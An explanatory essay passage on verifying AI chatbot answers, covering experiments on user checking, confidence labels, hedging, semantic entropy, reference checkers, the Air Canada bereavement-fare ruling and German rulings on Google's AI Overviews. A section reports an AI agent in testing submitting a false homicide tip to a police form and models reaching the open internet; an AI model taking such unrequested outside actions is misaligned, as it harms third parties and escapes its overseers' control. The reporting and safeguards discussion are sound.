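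Most people either checked every answer or checked none. Of 199 people, 82 looked something up on ordinary web pages (those without a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Overall, participants opened such pages for about 55% of the questions. If each person had decided separately for each question, with a 55% chance of looking, only about seven people would have checked all or none, instead of 145.

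They were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened them more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. This belief led them to reject more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, and it was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Participants who looked things up had more chances to catch the chatbot in a mistake, so checking may have lowered their trust and produced some of the link.

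Checking every answer or none was reasonable for people who had no idea which answers were wrong, because each of the six questions carried the same 10p bonus for a right answer. Since the chatbot was right half the time, even a perfect check would have earned only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. On money alone, the 63 people who checked nothing were right not to bother, and the 82 who checked every answer presumably wanted to get them right for their own sake. People may behave differently when a mistake could harm their health or lose them their job.

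The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. This warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer and multiplied the odds for a right answer by about 1.9, though the second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one was significant. Since the two effects were almost the same size, the simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

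### Clicks and what people say they do

Participants in this experiment rarely checked the sources the chatbot gave them. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from its links.

People also seldom follow the links in AI search summaries. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults. On Google results pages with an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. Not clicking isn't necessarily a mistake either, since many searches concern matters too minor to check.

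People report more checking in surveys than the click data suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said always. These answers are compatible with the click data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. People may also check by running a new search, the most common method in the survey, rather than by opening the links.

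When asked why they checked, 59% of survey respondents said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52% wanted to be sure before sharing it with others, and 39% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. The rule suggests that stakes should matter more than this. But people may not think of a question as "high-stakes" when a wrong answer would only embarrass them briefly in front of a colleague, even if avoiding that embarrassment is why they check before sharing an answer.

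### Whether checking exposes the error

Searching helps people recognise false answers when good sources are easy to find. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults rated nine AI answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were accurate, three contained a subtle fabrication and three a glaring one. Some participants saw only the answers, others also saw the top three Google results, and the rest had to search for themselves.

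| | Accurate answers | Subtle fabrications | Glaring fabrications | Gap between accurate and subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search required | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

The search results lowered people's ratings of false answers but not of accurate ones, so people became better at telling the two apart. Those who ran their own search also rated accurate answers more highly. But they still gave the subtle fabrications an average rating of 3.42, above the middle of the scale, and were more confident in those ratings than people who saw no search results.

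The conditions were favourable because the researchers made the search compulsory and typed the query in advance, and about 91% of searches returned at least one correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that checking can work, but not whether people choose to do it.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because the researchers looked for subjects on which sources disagree and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. When the chatbot answered elephants, a quick search could easily turn up a page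 supporting that answer.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI systems as a way to check a chatbot's answers, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who used other AI systems more were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. Some other difference between these people could explain the result. The link was also significant only when the first chatbot was right. The researchers found no reliable benefit when it was wrong, which is when a check matters.

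Knowing more about AI seemed to improve people's checks without making them more frequent. Participants who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were no more likely to look things up, but they found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong.

### Judging an aid

Developers have tried many ways to help readers decide which answers to doubt. Most experiments on these aids measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers. It also matters whether people reject more right ones, because an aid can simply make them doubt every answer more, as labelling headlines as AI-generated did.

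Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer to the public or their staff. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person may check an answer and still miss the error, they add. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance but few measured scepticism, so it is often unclear why a warning or other aid worked or failed.

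They also point out that people use such a chatbot to get something done, such as changing a booking, and do not see themselves as testing its accuracy. Participants in most experiments on hallucinations know that the study is about accuracy, so an aid that works for them may be less helpful to a customer in a hurry.

### Hedged wording

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people medical questions along with an AI search tool's answers, some of which began with a first-person expression of doubt like the one in the title. These hedges made people agree with the tool less often and answer more questions correctly, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

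The rise in accuracy is encouraging, because indiscriminate doubt would have led people to reject correct answers too. However, Yazan and colleagues note that people with the AI tool were less accurate overall than people without it.

Hedging can help readers only if a model hedges more often when it is wrong. If it begins every answer with "I'm not sure", readers can't tell which answers to doubt. Hedging also helps little when it is rare, and most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined in Humanity's First Exam contained no sign of doubt.

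### Confidence labels

A label can show the model's confidence separately from the answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several designs on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. Some replies were wrong. They recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The researchers showed both high and low confidence with right replies and with wrong ones.

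People who saw high confidence rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct replies also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The meaningless confidence label affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct, and both effects were small.

The researchers assigned the confidence labels without regard to accuracy, so the labels couldn't help people tell right replies from wrong ones, and they changed ratings of both by similar amounts. If every right reply had been labelled high confidence and every wrong one low, the gap in ratings would presumably have doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 points, a real but small improvement. Steyvers and colleagues found a clearer benefit from explanations worded to match the model's own confidence.

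Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Another wanted to use the figure to decide "how much research I should put in myself". This use fits the rule well, as long as the figure really is the chance that the answer is right.

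Confident errors also harm the developer by reducing trust in its chatbot. Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when they learned that a reply was wrong, but rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Warren and colleagues found the largest falls after wrong replies given with high confidence, and suggest that developers err on the side of caution. Too much caution would make the label less useful, because readers would check correct answers unnecessarily.

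### Highlighting or hiding doubtful text

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so readers can't tell from a single label for the whole answer which statements to check. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared ways of marking individual statements. They showed 148 of their colleagues at IBM ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the statements were false. Participants imagined they were journalists, read four biographies with a link to each person's Wikipedia page, and judged whether one statement about each person was correct.

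| Version of the biography | Judgments that were right | Opened the Wikipedia link | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False statements highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True statements highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False statements removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False statements made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

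The orange highlights did surprisingly badly. They were based on human annotators' true or false labels, so readers could have judged every statement correctly by rejecting only the orange ones. Perhaps some participants misread the colour as emphasis, or took the highlights as a substitute for checking. Fewer of them opened the Wikipedia link, but each version had only about 30 readers, so both that difference and the gap between orange highlights and plain text could be chance.

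Readers made significantly better judgments when false statements were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Making a statement vague meant, for example, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Both approaches also scored higher than plain text, but not significantly. Part of the improvement came from the changed text rather than from readers' judgment, since people are less likely to accept a false statement that the answer no longer contains.

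A real system would have to find the false statements automatically, and it would make mistakes. Suppose it removed 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones. In 100 statements like those in the biographies, it would remove about 34 false ones and 6 true ones. If only 2 in 100 were false, it would remove more true statements (9.8) than false ones (1.6). Hiding doubtful text is therefore most useful for models that make a lot of errors. Readers also can't check a statement that has been removed, so with a more accurate model it may be better to keep the text and mark it as doubtful.

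Other research on highlights is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which highlighting uncertain text lowered people's reliance on answers without improving their judgment, since they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

### Showing the evidence for each claim

An interface can make checking easier by putting the evidence beside each claim instead of marking doubt. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for questions about research papers. The interface splits both the AI answer and the papers into single claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

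Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two texts of about 300 words, both written by an AI model about four papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. They trusted the language model less when using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they left about as much of the AI text unchanged, with a similarity to the original of 0.75 compared with 0.73. They were no more or less confident in the result, and found PaperTrail harder to use.

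Participants seem to have had doubts but not acted on them, probably in part because of time pressure. They had about 20 minutes for each task, on papers they didn't know. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". In terms of the rule, the display may have made people think errors were more likely, but it also took time to learn and read, so checking still took too long to be worthwhile.

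Another problem is that Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by counting how many words people changed, so someone who checked a claim, found it correct and left it alone looks the same as someone who never read it. One participant made no edits but asked the system several questions to test its accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail made people better at separating right claims from wrong ones. The best evidence that any display of sources does this still comes from the Theta experiment, in which links alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

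An interface can also save effort by pointing readers to the few claims most worth checking. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a reader has time to check 20, with an 80% chance of catching each error they check. If they choose claims at random, they will check about 2 wrong ones and find 1.6 errors on average. If the system marks 20 claims that include 8 of the wrong ones, they will find 6.4 on average. But they may then trust the other 80 claims completely, although 2 of those are wrong.

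Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a system that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. In a trial, 18 people could do only a limited amount of checking. With the system, they checked more efficiently and directed their effort better than they did with simple confidence cues, and they found the work less demanding. The trial was small and checking was the assigned task, so it is unclear whether people would use the system for their own questions.

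### Warnings

The simplest aid is a one-line warning that the AI can make mistakes, but it is also among the least effective, according to the review by Blanchard and colleagues. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without its standard warning, and the warning made no significant difference to how closely they followed the advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

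A standing warning appears beside every answer, so it can at most change a reader's estimate of the average error rate. Regular users probably already know that chatbots make mistakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% had noticed at least one false answer in the previous 30 days. Companies may also undo the warning by advertising the same chatbot as reliable.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) ran an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities from pictures. They compared three aids: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the aids generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

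Specific warnings seem more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For a chatbot, the description might be that its answers about benefits often ignore differences between the four nations of the UK, a fault Full Fact found. A reader in Scotland would then know which answers to check. Someone has to find the pattern of errors first, and the descriptions need updating whenever the model changes.

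### Forced delay

Some designs slow people down to make them think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people make decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI system. One version showed the suggestion only after a wait, another required people to make their own decision first, and a third showed the suggestion only if people asked for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

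The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it is weak evidence about delay alone. A delay gives the reader no information about whether the answer is right. It might help someone who knows enough to spot the mistake but would otherwise have accepted the answer without thinking. For someone who knows nothing about the subject, waiting 30 seconds takes as long as a quick check of the museum's website and is much less likely to expose an error. People can also avoid the delay by switching to a faster chatbot, so it is most practical where an employer or hospital controls which system its staff use.

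## How to check an answer, including one no person has reviewed

Checking an answer helps only if the check tests the right claim. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver. Moffatt also phoned the airline about the discount, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. But the chatbot was wrong about when to apply, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned that. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), includes enough of the chatbot's answer to check it more fully. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the steps for checking its answer are the same either way.

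### Six steps

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Pick the claims that the decision depends on.
3. Test that each reference for those claims exists.
4. Read the passage that is supposed to support the claim.
5. Look for a source that doesn't derive from the first one.
6. Stop when nothing you are likely to find would change the decision.

Moffatt had to decide whether to book at full fare and claim the discount later. The chatbot's answer contained at least four claims.

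| Claim | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Air Canada reduces fares after a death in the immediate family | Yes |
| Customers who have already travelled can apply | Yes |
| They have 90 days from the date of the ticket | Only if they can apply after travelling |
| They should use the Ticket Refund Application form | Hardly, since the airline could redirect them to another form |

The employee had already confirmed that reduced fares existed, so the claim most worth checking was the one the chatbot had told Moffatt, that customers could apply after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to an Air Canada page titled "Bereavement travel". But according to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

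Other kinds of reference take more work. A reader can enter an article's DOI at doi.org, but should compare the title and authors on the page that opens, because an invented reference may have a different work's DOI. Readers can look up books in a library catalogue and judgments in the court's own database. A Google Scholar listing isn't enough, since it may exist only because other papers copied the invented reference. Searching the source for the key number or phrase is usually the quickest way to find the passage. A search for "27" in Illingworth's paper on poetry would have shown within seconds that the memory finding wasn't there.

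Moffatt would then have had two contradictory statements from the same company. A travel site that had copied either one would have added no evidence. The best way to check a company's own rules is to read the contract, which Air Canada calls its tariff, or to get an employee's written reply to the exact question. The best way to check a fact about the world is to find a source with its own access to the evidence, so ten news sites that repeat one press release count as only one source.

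Moffatt could have stopped checking there, because the decision no longer depended on which statement was right. Two tickets at the reduced fare would have cost $969.48 with taxes and charges. Paying full fare and applying later would have cost the same if the chatbot was right, and $1,640.36 if it was wrong. Asking for the reduced fare before flying would therefore have cost no more in either case, provided the airline could arrange it in time.

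These totals are the sums of the itemised prices in the ruling, and they differ from the tribunal's own. The tribunal's total was $10 too low for the price paid and $10 too high for the reduced price, so it awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages instead of $670.88. It also treated a correct subtraction by Moffatt as an error. Official documents written by people can contain mistakes too, and mistakes in arithmetic are among the easiest to find.

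### Lateral reading

When a link leads to an unfamiliar site, reading the page closely may not help much. Professional fact-checkers usually leave the page and look up what others say about its publisher, a practice researchers call lateral reading.

Wineburg and McGrew, in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), watched ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task involved two American organisations of paediatricians, a large professional body and a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Historians and students tended to stay on a page and were often misled by features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the organisation, and reached better conclusions in less time. The participants were few and differed in training, so the study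 can't show that the technique alone made the difference.

A later field experiment is better evidence. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested 499 American high school students. Those who had six lessons on the technique improved more at judging websites than those in ordinary classes. Neither study involved AI answers, but the skill applies directly to the pages that AI answers link to.

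The site News-USA Today, for example, describes its reporting as "grounded in verifiable sources and public documents". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that the site had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months. When EFF tried the contacts listed on the site, nobody answered. Then, on 9 June, the site quoted a sixth invented person as EFF's executive director. The mission statement and named experts on the site would not reveal the problem, but a reader could find it by looking for the names on EFF's own staff page, where none of them appear.

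Lateral reading, which means checking what other sources say about a site, requires reading their full assessment. Media Bias/Fact Check's *News-USA Today* rates the site "Least Biased" because it has no consistent political agenda. A reader who stopped there would miss the site's "Questionable" rating, which it received for unverifiable staff, hidden ownership, missing source links and content that AI probably helped write.

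The experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news don't necessarily contradict this advice, because the result may depend on what people search for. Searching for a false claim can bring up other pages that repeat it, whereas searching for the publisher's name is more likely to bring up its critics. The reader also has to scroll past any AI summary of the publisher, which is another unverified answer. The Oregon man accused of posing as a football player allegedly planted the sources for such a summary.

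### Asking the same model again

Some checks need no outside source. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues.

*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. A program collects *K* answers to the same question. A second language program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as agreement. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

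semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Dividing by ln *K* puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of seven, two and one | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 1 |

Long answers need a different procedure because they contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes one that generates 25 fresh replies and sorts them by whether they support a given claim, contradict it or do neither. The claim's score is the entropy of the split across those three groups. A detail that none of the 25 replies mentions is likely to be invented, but it scores zero, the same as a claim they all support, because all the replies fall into one group.

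Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gave the same wrong answer five times, so its semantic entropy was zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of the hallucinations from Llama 3 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, ten attempts produced identical text. The researchers propose training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which would make these errors easier to detect.

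Agreement between a model's repeated answers is stronger evidence that they are correct if the model rarely repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and its answers agree on 90% of the questions it gets right. If they also agree on 12% of those it gets wrong, a set of matching answers has only a 1.5% chance of being wrong. If they agree on 90% of those it gets wrong, the chance stays at 10%, so agreement provides no evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam looked more like the second case. Repeating a question may therefore reveal less as models improve, because the remaining errors are the ones they make consistently.

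Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that need less computation. Some read a model's internal activity while it answers, and others predict from the question alone whether the answer will be right. Only people with access to the model's internals can use these. An ordinary reader can ask a question three times in new conversations and distrust the answer if the replies conflict, though matching replies are only weak evidence that it is right.

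### Asking a second model, or a reference checker

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions and both be right on about 810, so at least about 98.8% of the answers they agree on will be right. If they instead share 50 errors, with the same wrong answer each time, and make their other errors on different questions, they will agree on 900 answers and be right on 850 of them, or 94.4%. Comparing their answers will then reveal only half of the first model's mistakes.

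Real models share errors, as they did on Humanity's First Exam. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and those that can search the web may find the same false page, as several did with bixonimania.

A second model is more useful for finding evidence than for judging whether an answer is correct. A reader can give it the source, ask for the exact sentence that supports a claim, and then search the source for that sentence. The search will fail if the model invented the quotation. If the sentence is there, the reader can judge whether it supports the claim, though the model may have left out a nearby sentence that changes its meaning.

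Automatic reference checkers, like the Free Law Project's tool for legal citations, can raise many false alarms. Most references are real, so a checker with even a small error rate will flag many of them. If 4 in 1,000 references are invented, roughly the rate on arXiv in August 2025, a checker that fails to find 1% of real works will flag about 10 real references along with the 4 invented ones, and someone then has to look up all 14. The checker will also miss an invented work that has already entered its catalogue.

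### Systems that publish or act without a reviewer

These checks all assume that someone reads the answer before it does harm. EFF could not establish how News-USA Today produces its articles, or whether a person reviews them. Running such a site takes very little work. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) covers a supposed local news site with invented reporters, whose operator ran 17 similar sites across the United States. Each needed a $10 domain name and a text prompt, from which an AI assistant could produce the site and its staff biographies. When several local news sites report the same thing, they may therefore have the same owner and no reporters.

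An AI agent can also make a false statement that nobody asked for. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

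The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and puts the delay at two months.

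Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for this tip, but mainly because the site treated it as spam. If the site had forwarded it, a detective would have received a plausible claim about a real killing with no witness to contact.

To prevent this kind of mistake, a developer could let the agent read pages and fill in forms freely, but require a person's approval before it submits anything to an outside organisation. This would slow the agent down only at steps that it can't undo. Anthropic has since restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

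### Signed records, logs and audits

When nobody reviews an answer in advance, other safeguards can partly replace a reviewer. One is a signed provenance record, which shows where a piece of content came from. The best-known system is C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC helped to found. The publisher's software computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, along with details such as the tool that made the file. The reader's software computes the code again and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the codes won't match.

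Such a record shows where content came from, but not whether it is true. News-USA Today could sign every article, and the signatures would be valid even on those with invented quotations. Deloitte's signature on its Australian report would have correctly identified Deloitte as the publisher, even though the report cited a nonexistent book. A missing record means little, because most honest publishers don't sign their pages and many websites strip records from uploaded files. Knowing the origin can still help, though. If AI agents had to identify themselves when they submit a form, the Philadelphia site could have rejected the tip immediately.

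A log records what a system read and did. For an AI answer, it could list the searches, the pages retrieved and the passages the model used, so that an investigator could tell whether an error came from a false page or from the model's summary. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in research tools this way. A log doesn't prevent mistakes, and someone has to read it to find them. The AI company usually holds the log, so outsiders depend on the company to search it honestly and report what it finds.

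Outsiders can test a random sample of a system's answers. Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots are a small version of this. If a share *r* of answers is bad, the chance that an auditor who checks *n* of them at random finds at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers that are bad | Answers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
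| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every bad answer, which takes time and expertise. The auditor should also choose the sample, since a company that chooses its own can avoid the questions its system handles badly. Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare and serious ones, which developers have to look for in complete logs. An auditor who put common customer questions to Air Canada's chatbot would probably have asked about bereavement fares. But Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

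### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can do one large part of the reviewer's work. People or AI models write a theorem and its proof in full formal detail in Lean, a programming language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the check succeeds, the proof is correct, no matter who wrote it or how long it is. A fluent argument with a gap will fail the check, though it could easily get past a tired referee.

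People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than two is divisible by seven, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A mistaken assumption deep in a long theorem can also leave it with no cases to apply to. Definitions can also differ from everyday usage. In Lean's whole numbers, which start at zero, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that uses subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

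Mathematicians guard against this by reading the definitions, trying the statement on small cases and proving simple consequences that should follow from it. They can also have Lean list the assumptions behind a proof, which reveals any step the author left unproved. People still have to do some of the checking, but reading a one-page statement takes far less work than reading a 300-page proof.

Formal proof works only on claims that can be stated exactly. It can show that a program never divides by zero, if someone has described the program and the requirement precisely, but it can't show that Air Canada pays refunds after travel, because that depends on what the airline has agreed to do. Even when Lean has checked a theorem, an AI model's English description of it may overstate what was proved, and a reader who can't follow the formal version has to trust someone who can.

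### Legal liability

A company that has to pay for wrong answers has a reason to check them itself. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. Moffatt received $812.02, including interest and fees, fifteen months after buying the first ticket.

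An award of $812 is small for an airline, and few people would spend so long pursuing it. If one misled customer in 100 won that much, each wrong answer would cost the company about $8 on average, which might not pay for much checking. A small-claims ruling from British Columbia also doesn't bind other courts.

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews began to answer "Yes" to searches about whether a Munich publisher ran a scam, and associated the publisher with companies that trap people in subscriptions. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that none of the links shown supported this connection. The first source in both disputed Overviews was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher or its subsidiary. The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process the email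 and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repeat. German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they list, and liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims not found in any source. It added that the victims could not sue the linked sites, which had never made the claims, so they would have no adequate remedy unless Google was liable.

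Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this because the Overview read as a complete answer and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. It also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. This is hard to dispute, since a company that promotes a product as a way to avoid reading the sources can't easily rely on users having read them.

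The publishers won only part of their case. They failed to prove that a claim about a debt collection agency was false. They also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions unethically, but it appeared in neither Overview, and the court would not ban something that readers might merely infer. The ruling is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

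*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes how other German courts have moved in the same direction on different legal grounds. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, but dismissed the case because the Overview in question was not false. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision could settle part of the question nationwide.

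These rulings protect people harmed in different ways. Moffatt lost money by relying on a company's answer about its own policy, while the Overviews damaged the reputation of the Munich publishers, who hadn't relied on them. Neither case decides whether someone who follows a search summary's false advice about a medicine can recover damages from the company that produced the summary. A person misquoted by News-USA Today would also have to find the site's owner before suing, and EFF got no answer from the contacts listed there.

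### What an ordinary reader can't check

A reader can't verify some claims, even with time and a good method. Claims that something doesn't exist, such as "no court has ruled on this", are among the hardest to verify. A single ruling would disprove the claim, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The most a reader can do is ask which databases the system searched and whether they would have included a relevant ruling.

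Other claims depend on evidence that isn't public, such as a company's internal figures, a sealed court file or a private person's history. The English child whose prosecutor relied on a nonexistent judgment couldn't have known this until the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the record. A claim may also have only one source. If only one laboratory has measured something, readers can't compare its result with an independent one, however many articles repeat it.

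Readers sometimes can't judge an answer even when they can read its source. An AI answer may accurately cite a trial showing that a drug is safe for healthy adults, but finding the passage won't tell a patient with kidney disease whether the result applies to them. Similarly, when an answer cites five experts for the claim that "most experts" hold a view, a reader can confirm that those five hold it, but not that most do, because that depends on whom the system left out.

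Readers also can't check a model's account of its own work without a log. If an answer begins with "I compared twelve studies", the reader can open the twelve links but can't tell whether the model read them or wrote the conclusion before looking for links. The developer could settle this by publishing the log of retrieved pages with the answer.

For claims like these, readers can sometimes limit the harm from a mistake. Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. Others can buy a refundable ticket, or wait for a test result before changing a treatment. When that isn't possible, they need someone with the relevant knowledge or access. For example, a pharmacist can see from a patient's record that their kidneys are weak, and knows whether the trial included anyone like them.

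## What relying on AI does to human judgement

A pharmacist who notices that an AI answer is wrong for a particular patient draws on years of training and practice. If AI takes over the work that builds this knowledge, fewer people may gain it, and those who have it may lose it. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, mostly in short experiments with students and paid volunteers.

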